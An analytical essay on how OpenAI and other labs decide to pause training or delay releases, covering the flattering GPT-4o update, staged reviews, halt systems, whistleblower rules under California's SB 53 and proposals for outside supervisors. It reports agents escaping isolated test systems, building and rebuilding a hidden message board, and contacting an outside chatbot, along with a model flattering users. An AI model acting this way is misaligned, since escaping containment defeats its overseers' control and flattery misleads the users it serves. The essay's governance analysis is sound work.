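In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

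That dispute was about the last weeks before a release, and more recent dates suggest that this period can still be short. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", the top category of cyber ability in its safety rules. It had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks later, although testing must have begun before the August decision.

The larger change is that danger now arises earlier, during development. OpenAI's most serious known failures in 2026 happened while it was training and testing models, before there was anything to release, so a longer test at the end would not have prevented them.

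### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained a week later how the update had been approved. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

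The user trial was a poor test for flattery, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this had weakened the training that limited flattery. The new training and the trial therefore both favoured flattering answers. The expert testers were the most independent check the company had, but they could not yet say what was wrong.

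OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

The company then said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if they were hard to measure and the user trial looked good. It also planned to test for flattery, run an early trial with volunteers and give more weight to hands-on testing. Testers' hunches will sometimes be wrong, so the new rule will delay some good updates, but delaying a personality change by a few days does little harm.

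OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case that went better. The company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access.

### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the July breach of Hugging Face, in which agents under test escaped their isolated systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the warning signs, drawing on an account by a United Nations scientific panel. Engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents had built a message board. OpenAI wiped it and rebuilt the service they had used for it, but the agents built another message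 board within days after testing restarted.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave the breach and the early evidence about Astra as the two reasons for slowing down. Immediately after the breach, the company stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

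The second pause began after an escape on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filtering and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

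It is uncertain how much speed contributed to the incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told them that the company had lacked some controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. Slower training would have helped only if OpenAI had used the extra time to add the missing controls.

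Most of this account, including the timings, comes from OpenAI, but outsiders have checked parts of it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own reports on the July breach. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, they said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

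Independent checks of research claims seem to be uncommon in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI behave as intended. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack test of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28 per cent.

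### Staged reviews and written safety cases

In November 2026 OpenAI set out its revised procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. The table summarises these stages, based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers and automated runs, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
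| Internal use | Employees, with access to the internet and the company's code and messages | Tests of behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and the public | The same kinds of tests and filters, plus investigation of misuse |

At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Before a release, the company also reviews the warnings that monitoring raised during internal use, and outside testers examine the most capable models. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

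In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, to explain why it is safe enough to proceed. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so its present documents do not yet reach that standard.

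Even a modest document could help people object, because it gives them a specific claim to dispute. If OpenAI had written one for the GPT-4o update, it might have had to name the test that ruled out flattery, and would then have found that it had no such test.

### Deciding to halt and carrying out the halt

OpenAI has built a central system that can stop any model running on its research computers. *Control Room* reports that the model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which doesn't include the time somebody takes to make that decision.

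In the September escape, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run by hand. The episode lasted up to 2 hours 48 minutes.

The new system would have saved nearly all of those two and a half hours if staff had already decided to stop and were struggling to do so, but almost none if they were still deciding.

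Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff should pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If the September alert had that priority, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. The table adds the 35-second halt to different decision times.

| How long staff take to decide | Time from escape to halt |
|---|---|
| They decide as soon as they acknowledge the alert | About 19 minutes |
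| They use the full 30 minutes after the alert | About 46 minutes |
| They take two and a half hours after acknowledging it | About 2 hours 49 minutes |

The 30-minute rule may therefore do more for safety than a faster switch, if people follow it. It also shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue, who must show that the alarm is false. Before the GPT-4o release, people with doubts had to justify waiting.

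Neither measure helps when nobody understands a warning. About two months passed between the first signs of trouble in May and the audit in July, and a halt system is useless during such a period. Some harm also takes less than 35 seconds; for example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

### Who can delay a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to the news report *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, the committee's independence is unclear because its members also sit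 on the full board.

Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Other companies also make the release decision internally. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model was safe enough to release. If they decided to proceed, they had to tell the board and a trust that helps choose the board's members. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required an internal governance body to find the safety argument adequate before the company released a model with certain dangerous abilities.

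METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies commonly set conditions for halting development and planned both internal and external oversight. However, oversight can be limited to observation, and Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

Release rules may also fail to cover decisions made before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers the company's released models but only some of the risks from models it uses internally. The July breach began before release, so someone also needs to be responsible for deciding whether to start or continue a research run.

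OpenAI has meanwhile split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives one argument for the change, which is that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed". Spreading the specialists out may bring them closer to the people who decide, but it could also leave nobody with an overall view, as happened with the separate databases before the Minab strike.

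### How staff raise concerns

Since September 2026, any OpenAI employee has been able to flag an incident in which a model misbehaved and ask the company to disclose it. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, while more complicated cases take longer. The Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, and employees can appeal its decisions to senior leaders.

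This should be a large improvement. The earliest of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed that month had happened about eleven months earlier, in October. Disclosure can also prompt others to look for the same fault. After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched some 141,000 records of its own tests. It eventually found four incidents in which its models had got into real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A right to have an incident published helps people learn from a mistake, but dissenters need a right to delay a release if they are to prevent one.

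Staff also watch what happens to colleagues who speak up. By early October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, who disputed their dismissals in an open letter. They warned that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI defended its decision and alleged a breach of trust (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

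The two sides' statements do not settle who was right. Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the researchers, others may become more cautious unless they can tell which conduct was unacceptable. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI laboratories alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives later asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed. OpenAI had already resumed training on 1 October.

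People at Anthropic have publicly raised concerns in other ways. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September and said that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's safety methods, stayed and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite both statements. Resigning can draw attention to a problem, but the company then loses someone who might have objected to its next decision.

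### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

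The law also forbids these developers to punish certain employees for reporting a danger. The protection has several limits:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears something alarming would have to rely on other laws.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
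- The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. These provisions do not protect a leak to a journalist.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. A month is a long time in this industry, where OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 about a month apart.

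None of this gives an employee the power to stop a release. A tester with the vague unease that some people felt about GPT-4o would probably not qualify for protection, because flattery is hard to present as a catastrophic risk. To raise most doubts, staff still depend on managers who want to hear them and on the quick ways of objecting that their company provides.

### The case for an outside power to stop a release

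Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people lose control of AI by giving it away, one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. They do not ask any company to slow down. They propose three measures:

- A named person owns each important decision. Before the company acts, it records the evidence, the objections and whether it could still reverse the choice. The public sees a summary, but only an outside supervisor sees who objected, so that junior staff can do so safely.
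- The supervisor works inside the laboratory with the same access as an employee, but is paid from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute. The supervisor can stop the company from starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model or letting agents work outside isolated systems.
- The company publishes how long it took to build each new model and how long an independent team took to check it. It also states in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

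A laboratory could publish its records, the two times and its rule without anyone's agreement. Giving outsiders the power to order a stop would require a contract, and a law if that power is to last. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI has committed to doing the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that an evaluator who can only warn is much weaker than a bank supervisor, who can give orders.

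The two published times would show the same uneven acceleration found in other organisations. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months and one outside team needs three months to check each. Over a year the company builds six models, but the team can check only four. A second team would clear the backlog, but each check would still end a month after the next model was ready. To close that gap, the teams would have to check faster or the company would have to wait longer between models.

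The scheme could fail because companies may manipulate both times, a long check may still be a poor one, and a supervisor may hesitate to use its power. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper relies mainly on such comparisons and acknowledges that theory does not show its measures would work.

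The July breach also fits the proposal less well than they suggest. Nobody at OpenAI decided to let the agents out, so a supervisor would have had no decision to block. An outsider with full access might have asked about the strange traffic in May, but so might OpenAI's own engineers. The case for an outside stop is stronger when a company knowingly takes a step it cannot undo. For something like the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could reverse in a day, an internal rule requiring the company to take testers' doubts seriously is probably enough.

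### The companies' case for moving fast

OpenAI makes its most specific argument for speed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company believes AI can briefly help people who defend computer systems more than it helps attackers. If companies wait, defenders may lose the chance to repair old software before attackers have equally good tools. This is a good reason to give capable models to defenders early, but a weaker reason to release them to everyone. OpenAI already restricts some of its cyber and biological capabilities to users it has vetted.

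Companies also argue that they learn about a model by releasing it gradually. OpenAI's long-running model supports this, since real use exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. But only a limited group inside the company was using the model at the time. Gradual release can therefore be cautious, as long as the company is willing to stop between steps.

The objection to slowing down that is hardest to answer is that a company that pauses alone may lose its place while others build the same thing, perhaps with less care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slower pace but says that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can go. Safety monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use.

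However, a laboratory can sometimes afford a short pause. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September demand for Astra was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A two-week pause is weak evidence of what stopping for six months would cost.

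Companies would want their rivals to join a longer pause. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause, but agreement may be hard to reach. Competition law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.
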